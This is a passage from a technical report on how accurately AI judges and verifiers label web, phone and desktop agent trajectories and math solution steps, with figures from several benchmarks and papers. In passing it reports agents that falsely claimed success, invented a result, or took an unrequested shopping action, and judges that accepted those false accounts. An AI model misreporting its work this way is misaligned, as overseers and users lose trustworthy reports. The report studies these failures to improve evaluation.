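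Long runs make things worse. On OSWorld, an older set of desktop tasks with its own checking programs, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once a run passed 16 steps, and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. (The checking programs make mistakes too, so some of these disagreements are probably not the judges' fault.)

### AgentRewardBench and newer judges

Earlier models were also lenient annotators. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six researchers who work on web agents label 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five collections of tasks. Only one agent's runs on one collection, about 100 trajectories, had a second annotator. The two annotators agreed 89.3% of the time, a figure people often quote as if it covered the whole benchmark.

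GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 12 judges tested, at 69.8%, and recognized 83% of the real successes. Errors at this rate distort an agent's measured performance. On WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, the experts labeled 33% of the attempts by an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL as successful, while the GPT-4o judge labeled 53% as successful.

The fixed rules that come with these task collections had the opposite problem. Their precision was 84%, but they recognized only 56% of successes. In one task, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the answer because only the name was allowed.

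Lù and colleagues read through the GPT-4o judge's errors and found several cases in which it had accepted the agent's false account of what it did. One agent tried repeatedly to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning. Another agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened an item in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed. These few cases don't show how common such errors are.

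Newer models tend to be stricter judges. Rosset and colleagues ran the judge that comes with WebVoyager, a collection of web tasks, with an older and a newer model on 140 trajectories that their own experts had labeled. With GPT-4o, the judge accepted 45% of the failed attempts and rejected 24% of the successful ones. With GPT-5.2, it accepted 10% of the failures but rejected 44% of the successes. A second judge, WebJudge, changed in the same way. So the newer model made fewer errors of one kind partly by making more of the other. This is usually a good trade when filtering training data from a large surplus of attempts.

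Precision also depends on how a judge checks the work. Meta's *ARE* (2025) tested two verifiers built on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 450 hand-labeled trajectories from a simulated smartphone. In the first, the model received the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt and gave an overall verdict, with a precision of 53%. In the second, a program matched each of the agent's actions to a correct action that a person had written in advance, and used the model only to compare free text such as the body of an e-mail. This verifier's precision was 99%, but it requires someone to write the correct actions for every task, and each task must have essentially one right solution.

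### Checking the experts

For part of their benchmark, CUAVerifierBench, Rosset and colleagues had two annotators from an outside company judge each of 106 web trajectories twice. The annotators first practiced on ten trajectories with known answers. For the first judgment, they saw the task, a list of criteria and the trajectory. For the second, they also saw the verdict and scores of the Universal Verifier, an AI verifier built on GPT-5.2, and said whether they agreed with it.

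On the first pass, two annotators agreed about the outcome 79.6% of the time, for a kappa of 0.57. On the second, they agreed 82.5% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.53 because a larger share of the labels were "failure", which made agreement by chance more likely. These figures imply that the share of "success" labels dropped from about 39% to about 25%. Judging how well the agent had worked was harder than judging whether it had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.45 on the first pass.

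Seeing the verifier's reasons changed 34 individual outcome judgments, or 16.6%. Of these, 33 changed to agree with the verifier (31 from success to failure and 2 from failure to success), and 1 changed to disagree with it.

Rosset and colleagues take this as evidence that the verifier detected failures that people had missed. One annotator's comments support this interpretation. The annotator described giving too much credit to workflows that looked mostly right. In one task, the agent found the right page of neighborhood maps but never gave the user the list. In another, it had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly but picked a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results.

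But deference could also explain why 33 of the 34 changes were in the verifier's favor. A confident, detailed explanation may persuade an annotator whether or not it is correct, and the study had no control for this, such as a second review without the verifier's reasons or one with deliberately wrong reasons. Agreeing with a verdict on the screen is also easier than reaching the same verdict from scratch.

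The direction of the changes is also weak evidence. This verifier is strict, so most of its disagreements with the annotators were over runs that they had labeled successes and it had labeled failures. An annotator who simply deferred to the verifier would usually have changed a label from success to failure.

Deference alone doesn't explain the data either. Before the annotators saw the verifier's output, their combined label differed from its verdict on about 22 of the 106 tasks. Afterwards it still differed on about 10, so the annotators kept their label in almost half of the disagreements. The Porsche and the missing list are also mistakes anyone can confirm from the record. Some of the 31 changes were therefore real corrections, but the study can't show how many.

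### Why the paper gives two kappas

The same doubt applies to the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with humans about as well as humans agree with each other. Rosset and colleagues base this claim on a kappa of 0.58 between the verifier and the human outcome labels on this set, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. However, an appendix gives 0.39 for the same verifier on the same trajectories.

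The two figures use different labels. The 0.58 comes from the labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's output, and the 0.39 comes from those they gave before. (The 0.58 is an average over three runs of the verifier. The appendix has 0.63 as its own figure for the later labels.)

A fair comparison uses the earlier labels to measure both the verifier's agreement with the humans and the humans' agreement with each other. On those labels, the first is 0.39 and the second is 0.57, so the claim of human-level agreement does not hold. The verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that the annotators first labeled successes, and 35% of those they still labeled successes at the end.

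The later labels are probably more accurate than the earlier ones, since at least some of the changes fixed real mistakes. But they can't serve as an independent test of the verifier that helped produce them.

### Errors and differing definitions

One of Rosset and colleagues' experts also reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench trajectories that the benchmark's annotators had labeled as successes, all from runs in which the agent stopped by itself within the step limit. The expert considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

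The 27% is the share of "success" labels that are wrong, so the precision is 73%, although Rosset and colleagues call the 27% a false positive rate. With a sample of 30, the true share could easily be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The estimate also depends on one person's reading, which applied guidelines that the original annotators never had.

Some of these disagreements are errors under any definition of success, such as counting a phone screenshot as a desktop screenshot. Others depend on the rules. In one trajectory from the annotator study, the agent listed the services available at several UPS locations. The services were plausible for UPS, and the annotator at first accepted the answer, but nothing the agent had seen showed them. A user who only wants a correct answer might be satisfied, but the run fails under the rule, also used by Sun and colleagues, that the agent must find its facts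 in the environment. Nobody has reported how many of the 8 disputed successes, or of the 31 changed judgments, are of each kind.

More annotators and more review can remove careless errors from a verifier's training labels. But if the instructions leave a question open, a larger panel will only settle it the way most annotators happen to lean, and the verifier will learn that preference.

The disputed labels also change how to interpret judges' scores on AgentRewardBench. If 27% of the successes labeled in the benchmark are failures by a stricter standard, a judge that applied that standard perfectly would accept only about 73% of the labeled successes and would look worse than the GPT-4o judge, which accepted 83%.

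These results complicate Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased. When people label trajectories, they seem to share the judges' bias toward accepting runs that look competent and end well. The hard subset of OSReward also suggests this, since many of its failed runs look like completed tasks and had misled some of the trained annotators.

### What "as accurate as a human expert" can mean

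How closely experts agree depends a lot on the material. The table gives the agreement between two human annotators in five studies. One of these, *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), does not involve agents. Its annotators read discussions between authors and reviewers of scientific papers and judged whether 300 of the reviewers' claims were supported.

| Study | What the annotators judged | Agreement | Kappa |
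|---|---|---|---|
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | Claims in peer reviews | not reported | about 0.96 |
| Lù and colleagues | Web trajectories, one agent | 89.3% | about 0.78* |
| Wang and colleagues | Phone trajectories | 88.4% | about 0.77* |
| Sun and colleagues | Web, phone and desktop trajectories | 83.3% | about 0.66* |
| Rosset and colleagues | Web trajectories, before seeing the verifier | 79.6% | 0.57 |

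\* Calculated here from the agreement and the share of successes.

The experts hardly ever disagreed about the peer-review claims, so their consensus was a clear standard for judging models. Two language models, with a person settling their disagreements, matched that consensus on 90.3% of the claims (a kappa of 0.87), which is good but below the experts' level. The standard is less certain for agent trajectories, and claims of human-level accuracy there depend on the comparison used.

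A judge's accuracy isn't directly comparable to the agreement rate between annotators, though the two are often compared, because when two annotators disagree, one of them is still right. In the phone study, the best judge matched the gold labels 90.9% of the time, and two annotators matched each other 88.4% of the time. If the labels the annotators agree on are correct, the average annotator is right in all of the 88.4% and half of the remaining 11.6%, or about 94% of the time, so these figures don't show that the judge was better than the annotators.

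The same reasoning implies that OSReward's average annotator was at most 92% accurate on all the trajectories they labeled, and at most 94% accurate on those the reviewers kept. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.7%. The best model judges of mid-2026 were therefore probably a few percentage points less accurate than a trained annotator on ordinary trajectories, at a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-5.5 judged the entire set for about $45, or less than 5 cents per trajectory.

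Even this comparison is slightly unfair to the judges, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the gold label. The comparison by Rosset and colleagues favors the verifier instead. They measured how often the verifier agreed with the combined label of at least two people, but how often the annotators agreed with each other. A combined label is less noisy than an individual one, so even an annotator no better than the others would agree with it more often than with another annotator's label.

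Errors in the gold labels also limit how finely one can rank the best judges. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 97%, and a judge that shares the annotators' leniency is marked correct when it repeats some of their mistakes. Sampling error on 1,019 trajectories adds nearly two points of uncertainty in either direction, so the 0.2-point difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is too small to show which is more accurate.

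A better test would leave out one annotator at a time and compare that annotator's labels and the judge's labels with those of the remaining annotators. The annotators would need to use the same written definition of success as the judge and finish labeling before seeing any of its verdicts.

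## Raising label accuracy with better prompts and procedures

A language model's accuracy in labeling attempts depends on its capability, its instructions, and the order in which it works. Rewording the instructions often raises accuracy by only a point or two. Developers have gained more by having the model write down what success would look like before it sees the attempt.

### Early prompt experiments

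In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model picks the better of two answers, and a reward model learns from those choices. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of labeling prompts, varied the prompt for Google's PaLM 2 and measured how often the model's choice matched a human annotator's. The comparison used pairs of answers rather than trajectories, with 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks: summarizing posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones.

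With basic instructions, asking the model to reason before choosing raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points on all three tasks. With detailed instructions like those given to human annotators, reasoning raised agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 78.0% and made almost no difference on the other two tasks. The detailed instructions alone added 1.3 points on summaries and had little effect elsewhere. Two worked examples added 2.7 points on harmlessness but lowered agreement on the other tasks, and eight cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

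The choice of model mattered far more. On summaries, the largest version of PaLM 2 agreed with the annotators 78.0% of the time and the smallest 62.7%. The models, especially the small ones, also favored an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

### How the Universal Verifier works

A better procedure can improve label accuracy more for trajectories, because the annotator has to find the relevant evidence in a long record and decide which flaws matter. Rosset and colleagues designed the Universal Verifier, whose verdicts the outside annotators reviewed, to deal with both problems. It takes a general model through a fixed series of steps, using about 2,000 lines of prompts and 3,000 lines of code, rather than training a model as a verifier.

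The model begins by writing a rubric from the task alone. In early versions, it wrote the rubric and scored the attempt in a single call, and it tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done. The prompt now also tells the model not to add criteria the user never asked for. In one task, an agent had to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also included criteria for ticket information and links, so the agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Under the improved rubric, it earned 5 of 6 and passed.

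The criteria must also be independent, so that an agent loses points for a mistake only once. Another agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. It lost points for choosing Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria apply only under a condition, such as reporting the price of a window seat if there is a direct flight. These criteria don't count toward the score if the condition isn't met.

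The model then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the few most relevant to each criterion go on to closer analysis, so a decisive screen in the middle of a long run has a good chance of being included. The model scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and text, and again with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims. A gap between the two scores can expose an invented result. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning method had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

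The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available. A separate model call then judges the outcome. No rubric written in advance can list everything an agent might do wrong, so another step looks for actions that nobody requested. This step caught an agent that put a coolant sensor in the shopping cart when its task was to compare shipping options for the sensor.

All this takes many calls. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 of them, compared with one for a simple judge.

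### A better procedure or a better model

One researcher developed the Universal Verifier over three weeks and 32 experiments, testing each version on 140 web trajectories that in-house experts had labeled. Agreement with the expert labels, measured by kappa, rose from near zero to about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gain to rubric design, but this is an informal estimate based on the order of the improvements, and the same change can look more important if it is made early.

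Switching to a stronger model alone helped less. Moving the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 made it stricter but raised kappa only from 0.31 to 0.43. For WebJudge, the other older judge, kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33 when it moved from o4-mini to GPT-5.2. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design rather than its model.

Their own tests with other models support a more precise conclusion. The table shows both procedures with both models on the 140 trajectories.

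| Procedure | Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 28% | 0.68 |

(The average over three other runs of the Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 is slightly worse, with rates of 1% and 32% and a kappa of 0.64.)

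The better procedure raises kappa by more than 0.2 with either model, while switching to the newer model raises it by 0.12 to 0.15. But most of the drop in false positives comes from the newer model. The Universal Verifier with GPT-4o still accepts more than a third of failed attempts, which would make it a poor filter for training data. The procedure mainly reduces how often the judge rejects good attempts, which is the bigger problem with a strict model such as GPT-5.2.

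Which model wrote the rubric mattered less. When GPT-4o scored attempts against GPT-5.2's rubric instead of its own, kappa for the outcome rose from 0.53 to 0.54. The largest gains from using GPT-5.2's rubric were 0.07 for o4-mini and 0.06 for GPT-5.1.

### Automating the prompt work

Rosset and colleagues also had an AI agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, do the design work. They gave it the code, the design principles and a way to test each version on the 140 trajectories, but replaced the prompts with placeholders. They told it to raise kappa, and any change that increased the false positive rate was automatically undone.

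The agent reached a kappa of about 0.55 in about a day, 5% of the time the expert had taken. The researchers describe this as roughly 70% of expert quality, though 0.55 is closer to 80% of 0.7. However, the principles and code the agent started with already contained much of what the expert had learned.

The agent mostly made small changes, such as adjusting a threshold or tightening the wording for one kind of failure, while the expert wrote broader rules. For example, after seeing the verifier fail attempts over minor problems, such as an unproven remark that most Coursera courses can be taken for free, the expert added an instruction to separate nitpicks from critical failures. Rules like this produced the largest increases in agreement.

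When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it found further improvements. The most effective one passed the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If the score was at least 95%, the model had to name a specific critical problem before it could call the attempt a failure. Another change made the model report which rules it had checked, because it often failed to apply rules in the prompts, which were about 1,800 lines long.

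### Fitting prompts to 140 trajectories

The later gains are hard to distinguish from chance, because kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 between runs with identical prompts. According to its log, while searching for better prompts, the agent rejected two sets of changes because kappa was lower than in an unusually good earlier run. It then repeated the test without any changes, got 0.64, and concluded that the good run had been lucky, so it restored and kept one of the rejected sets.

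The rule about false positives was even more fragile. The reported percentages imply that only 34 of the 140 trajectories failed on process. The agent undid two versions because the false positive rate on process had reached 5.9%, or 2 of those 34. The rate had probably been 1 in 34 before, so one more false positive was enough for the agent to undo a version. For outcomes, the percentages imply 59 failures, and a verifier that accepts none of them could still have an underlying false positive rate of up to about 5%.

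The prompts may also be overfitted, meaning they suit these 140 trajectories better than others. The expert and the agent both chose their prompts by their results on this set, and the kappas of 0.64 to 0.7 come from the same set. A second agent checked that no test examples had been copied into the prompts. But a prompt can fit a test set without quoting it, for example if a rule about nitpicks leads to the same labels these particular experts would give in a dozen borderline cases.

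The verifier's kappa against the outside annotators' first labels was only 0.39. Overfitting may explain part of the drop, but the tasks and annotators were also different. To separate these causes, developers would have to set aside some of the expert-labeled trajectories at the start and use them only for a final test of the finished prompts, with several runs.

### Agreement bias and self-grounded verification

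*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines agreement bias as the tendency of judges to approve flawed attempts. It measures this bias in 14 model configurations on about 1,300 trajectories from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images. The labels come from the benchmarks' own checking programs. The researchers first repaired VisualWebArena's programs, which then matched human labels in 98% of cases on a separate set.

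The usual ways of improving a judge helped little. On VisualWebArena, a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning caught 44% of failed attempts. It caught 47% with written reasoning, 48% with a majority vote over several reasoned answers, 53% with a prompt containing criteria written for this kind of task, and 55% with the model's built-in extended thinking.

Reasoning didn't help much because the model often used it to justify the attempt it was judging. Voting reinforces whichever verdict the model is more likely to give. In repeated samples, the model gave the right verdict on failed attempts only 48% of the time, so taking more votes could not be expected to correct its verdicts on them.

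When the judge could choose only between success and failure, it caught 36% of failures. Adding the option "partial success", which the researchers counted as failure, raised this to 47%. Apparently the judge would label some attempts incomplete that it would not label failures.

Andrade and colleagues' own remedy, self-grounded verification, uses two model calls. In the first, the model receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people typically accomplish such a task. In the second, it receives this description and the whole trajectory, and gives its verdict. If the task is to buy the cheapest product of some kind, the description will probably mention sorting by price, so the judge is more likely to detect when an agent hasn't done so. Like the Universal Verifier's rubric, the description sets a standard before the attempt can influence it.

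The table gives the results for four of the judges, without and with the extra call.

| Judge | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% | 60% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% | 68% → 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% | 74% → 81% |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% | 81% → 86% |

Accuracy rose in all 14 configurations, by 4 to 14 points, with generally smaller gains for stronger judges. The change is worthwhile even for GPT-5. With the extra call, GPT-5's acceptance of an attempt multiplies the odds that the attempt succeeded by about 6.5, up from about 4.

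The stricter judge also rejects a few more successes, some of which are debatable. For example, if an agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest, the checking program counts a success, but the judge rejects the attempt because the agent never compared prices.

Better verdicts also led to more useful feedback. On VisualWebArena, an agent working alone completed 45% of tasks. It completed 46% when it received comments from the ordinary judge during the attempt, and 54% when the comments came from the two-call judge.

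### Finer scores, repetition and separate criteria

When an AI judge reports a single score from 1 to 5, it discards the probabilities it assigned to the possible scores. Suppose it gives one attempt a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1, and another attempt a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. It reports the more likely score, 5, for both. The probability-weighted averages are 4.9 and 4.6, which rank the first attempt higher.

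Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use these averages as scores. They tested the idea with Gemini 2.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that work at a command line. Their measure is how often the judge scores a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task. They tried three changes:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Use the probabilities of 20 score levels instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
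| Average 16 evaluations instead of 1 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Combine three separate criteria instead of using one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The gains overlap, since all three comparisons end near 78%.

Much of the benefit of finer scores comes from breaking ties. An ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons, while the averaged scores never tied. In one example, two agents had each rewritten a slow database query, and only one had properly checked that the new query returned the same results. Over 100 evaluations, a judge with a 1–5 scale tied 88 times and scored the right attempt higher 12 times. The averages over 20 levels were higher for the right attempt 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times. With ties broken at random, the ordinary judge would have been right about 56 times, so the gain from finer scores is about 21 cases in 100.

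Repeating an evaluation reduces random variation but, as Kwok and colleagues note, not bias. In the PaLM 2 experiments, averaging over several sampled lines of reasoning even lowered agreement with people. Asking about each criterion separately can reduce bias, because a model given one broad question may focus on whatever stands out most. Kwok and colleagues ask whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of errors.

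The method requires the model's probabilities, which aren't available for several leading models. As a workaround, GPT-5.5 writes an analysis of both attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the analysis and scores the attempts. With a single evaluation, this combination was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

For labeling, these scores are best suited to ranking attempts at the same task. When GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, picking the highest-ranked one raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%. To turn the scores into success and failure labels, developers need a cut-off, and they need some attempts with known outcomes to choose it.

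### Where to spend expert labels

Experts can check only some labels, so it matters which ones they check. A simple approach is to have two models label everything and have a person decide the cases where they disagree, as in the study of peer-review claims described earlier.

The OSReward results give a rough idea of how much this would help on trajectories. The best two judges were each wrong about 10% of the time, and the kappa of 0.71 between top judges means that two of them disagree on about 14% of trajectories. Exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement, so both must be wrong on about 3% of all trajectories. An expert who is always right could therefore cut the error rate from 10% to 3% by reviewing only the disagreements, about one trajectory in seven. However, the expert would never see the errors that both judges make, which are the most likely to follow some visible feature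 that a verifier can learn.

Probably approximately correct labeling, the method of Candès and colleagues introduced in the section on theory, also sends doubtful cases to experts, but its random sample can include labels the model was confident about. With ε as the limit on the share of wrong labels and α as the accepted risk of exceeding it, the guarantee is

P(share of wrong labels in the finished dataset ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

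With both set at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the labels are wrong.

The proof uses the fact that as the uncertainty threshold rises, the procedure keeps more AI labels, so the number of errors among them can only stay the same or grow. The errors therefore first exceed the limit at a single threshold. The procedure can go past that threshold only if its estimated upper bound on the errors was too low there, and the bound is built so that this happens with probability at most α.

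The guarantee holds even if the model's uncertainty scores are poor, but the experts then have more to do. Suppose 10% of the AI labels are wrong and the limit is 5%. If the scores say nothing about where the errors are, experts must relabel half of the data. If the scores rank every wrong label above every right one, 5% is enough. (Both figures leave out the random sample and the safety margin.)

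Candès and colleagues tested the method with a limit of 5% on data that experts had already labeled. GPT-4o labeled the texts, and an image classifier labeled the photographs.

| What the labels describe | AI labels that were wrong | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 38% | 14% |
| Misinformation in texts | 19% | 18% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 25% | 28% |
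| Objects in photographs | 22% | 60% |

The savings depend on more than accuracy. The models made about as many errors on photographs as on misinformation, but the method saved three times as many expert labels on photographs. This is probably because the image classifier's probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-4o's stated confidence did.

A fixed rule is less reliable. When experts labeled every case with a stated uncertainty of at least 10%, the final error rate was 3% for political bias but 10% for global warming, and nobody could have known either rate without checking the labels.

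Using two models together saved more expert labels than using either alone. On political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. Candès and colleagues then trained a small model to choose between the two models for each article and to estimate the uncertainty of the chosen label, which raised the saving to 42%.

The guarantee assumes that the experts' labels are correct, so if the experts are too lenient, the finished labels can be too. The tests covered texts, images and protein structures, but not agent trajectories.

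## Verifiers trained on human labels and on AI labels, compared

The most direct way to test how much label accuracy matters is to train the same model on labels from different sources and compare the resulting verifiers. Most researchers who have done this worked with math problems, where the final answers are known and people can check every step. Labels from 2024 language models produced worse verifiers than human labels did. Labels from stronger models have since produced better ones, but those comparisons also changed the problems and solutions the verifiers learned from.

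### Three sources of step labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team trained several process reward models on three kinds of labels. These verifiers score each step of a solution, and all of them started as the same language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

Monte Carlo estimation labels the steps of a solution without an annotator, as long as the problem has a known answer. A language model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. The team labeled 860,000 solutions this way, then had a larger general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, check the same solutions paragraph by paragraph and stop at the first mistake. The human labels came from PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI published in 2023, in which annotators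 had marked individual steps of solutions to MATH, a collection of competition problems. PRM800K supplied about 264,000 examples after the team removed overlaps with the test data.

Monte Carlo labels record whether a model can still reach the answer from a step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is right. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model corrects it in 10% of its completions. If one success in eight completions is enough for a step to count as correct, this wrong step has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of counting as correct. On a hard problem, the model may succeed only 10% of the time even from a correct step, and 43% of such steps would then count as wrong. The verifiers got worse as the team required more successes per step.

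The labels also depend on which model writes the completions. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labeled 1,000 solutions with two different completion models. The two sets of labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels from PRM800K. The two matched on 66.5% of steps when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the completions.

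### Finding wrong steps and picking right answers

Zhang and colleagues tested the verifiers in two ways. The first test used ProcessBench, a set of solutions that people have checked step by step. The verifier must identify the first wrong step in each solution, or accept the solution if it has no errors. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first wrong step and the percentage of error-free solutions it accepts, so it is low if either percentage is low. In the second test, best-of-8 selection, each verifier picked one of eight solutions to every problem in seven math benchmarks, and was scored only on whether the final answers were correct.

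The table also includes the 72B judge itself, which did both jobs directly. GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and OlympiadBench has much harder ones. The average F1 covers these two sets and two others.

| Verifier | GSM8K: first error found | GSM8K: sound solutions accepted | OlympiadBench: first error found | OlympiadBench: sound solutions accepted | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
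| Trained on Monte Carlo labels | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Trained on the 72B judge's labels | 44.0% | 99.0% | 24.7% | 97.1% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Trained on human labels (PRM800K) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| The 72B judge itself | 62.8% | 96.9% | 38.7% | 92.6% | 61.2 | 65.5% |

The verifier trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. All of those labels came from MATH problems, and the verifier's lead was largest on MATH, where its F1 was 13 points above the runner-up's. But it also led by 11 points on OlympiadBench and by 8 on Omni-MATH, which are both harder. The verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels was the best of the three on GSM8K but rejected most of the error-free solutions on OlympiadBench. That fits how the labels are made, because on hard problems the completion model often fails even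 from a correct step.

The verifier trained on the judge's labels was more lenient than the judge. On OlympiadBench it found the first error in 25% of flawed solutions, compared with 39% for the judge. The theory of label noise predicts similar leniency toward any recognizable kind of mistake that the judge misses more than half the time. But the judge is ten times larger and writes out its reasoning before it decides, and either advantage could also explain the gap.

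### Why the order reversed

On best-of-8 selection, the three verifiers ranked in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. Suppose only one of the eight solutions has the right answer, and it contains two mistakes that cancel out. A verifier that is good at checking steps gives it a low score and picks a solution with a wrong answer, which counts as a failure. A verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels is more likely to pick the one with the right answer, because its labels reflect whether a solution could still reach the right answer from each step.

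The team checked a sample of solutions with right answers by hand and found flawed steps in a substantial share of them, especially on harder problems. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step. Averaged over the four problem sets, the verifier trained on PRM800K found the flawed step in 38% of these solutions, while a verifier trained on Math-Shepherd, an older public set of Monte Carlo labels, found it in 4%.

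The explanation is plausible, but the verifiers may hardly differ. The best and worst are one point apart, and the gap shrinks to less than 0.4 points without Minerva Math, a benchmark of 272 problems. Their scores on it were 41.9% and 37.1%, a difference of 13 problems. All three verifiers did worse than a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

The solutions in this test came from a Qwen model, as did the training solutions behind the Monte Carlo and judge labels, but the solutions in PRM800K came from an older OpenAI model. The verifier trained on PRM800K therefore had to judge an unfamiliar style of solution, which may have lowered its score by a few problems however accurate its labels were. The safest conclusion is that the three verifiers were about equally poor at selection, even though they differed greatly at finding errors.

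A verifier's performance also depends on how its step scores are combined. The team multiplied them, but argues that a verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels should use only the last step's score, because it already estimates the chance of a right final answer. Multiplying such estimates counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. The team's own verifiers did better with the last score than with the product, but three public verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels did slightly worse.

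### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

Monte Carlo estimation and the judge make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues tried keeping only the solutions for which both put the first error at the same step. They call this consensus filtering. (The filter for generative verifiers described earlier in the report has the same name, but it compares a written check with a known label.)

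Agreement between two labeling methods helps when their errors are independent. Suppose one method labels 65% of steps correctly and the other 80%. Both are right on 52% of steps and both are wrong on 7%, so they agree on 59%. Of the agreed labels, 88% are correct, which is better than either method alone. Agreement does not filter out errors that the two methods share.

Only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A verifier trained on these was about as good at finding errors as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. (*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, a later paper, gives 40% as the share removed, but the original paper says it is the share kept.)

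The team then applied the filter to 3 million solutions and kept 1.5 million. The resulting 7B verifier had an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the judge that had helped label its training data. It also picked the right answer 67.6% of the time in best-of-8 selection, which beat the majority vote. A verifier can therefore be more accurate than its annotator if enough of the annotator's errors are removed. In this case, better error detection came with better answer selection.

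Filtering also affected which kind of label worked best. A step can get either a yes-or-no label or the share of completions that succeeded, such as 3/8. The choice made little difference on the unfiltered data, but yes-or-no labels were clearly better on the filtered data. The team's explanation is that a step is either right or wrong, so labeling a correct step 3/8 trains the verifier to score it too low.

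But any such filter tends to discard difficult cases. In *Rethinking Reward Models*, for example, Lee and colleagues used a related filter for written checks on a collection of questions from 14 subjects, including law and health, and it removed mostly long solutions. The generative step verifiers trained on the rest tended to gain less over majority voting in subjects where the filter had changed the distribution of lengths more (a correlation of −0.63). Relabeling with a stronger model or relaxing the filter kept more solutions but didn't improve the verifiers.

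### Stronger annotators

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was a weak annotator by later standards. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used QwQ-32B as the annotator, a reasoning model that scores 81.6 on ProcessBench. Their verifier, ActPRM, started from the same 7B model as the Qwen team's.

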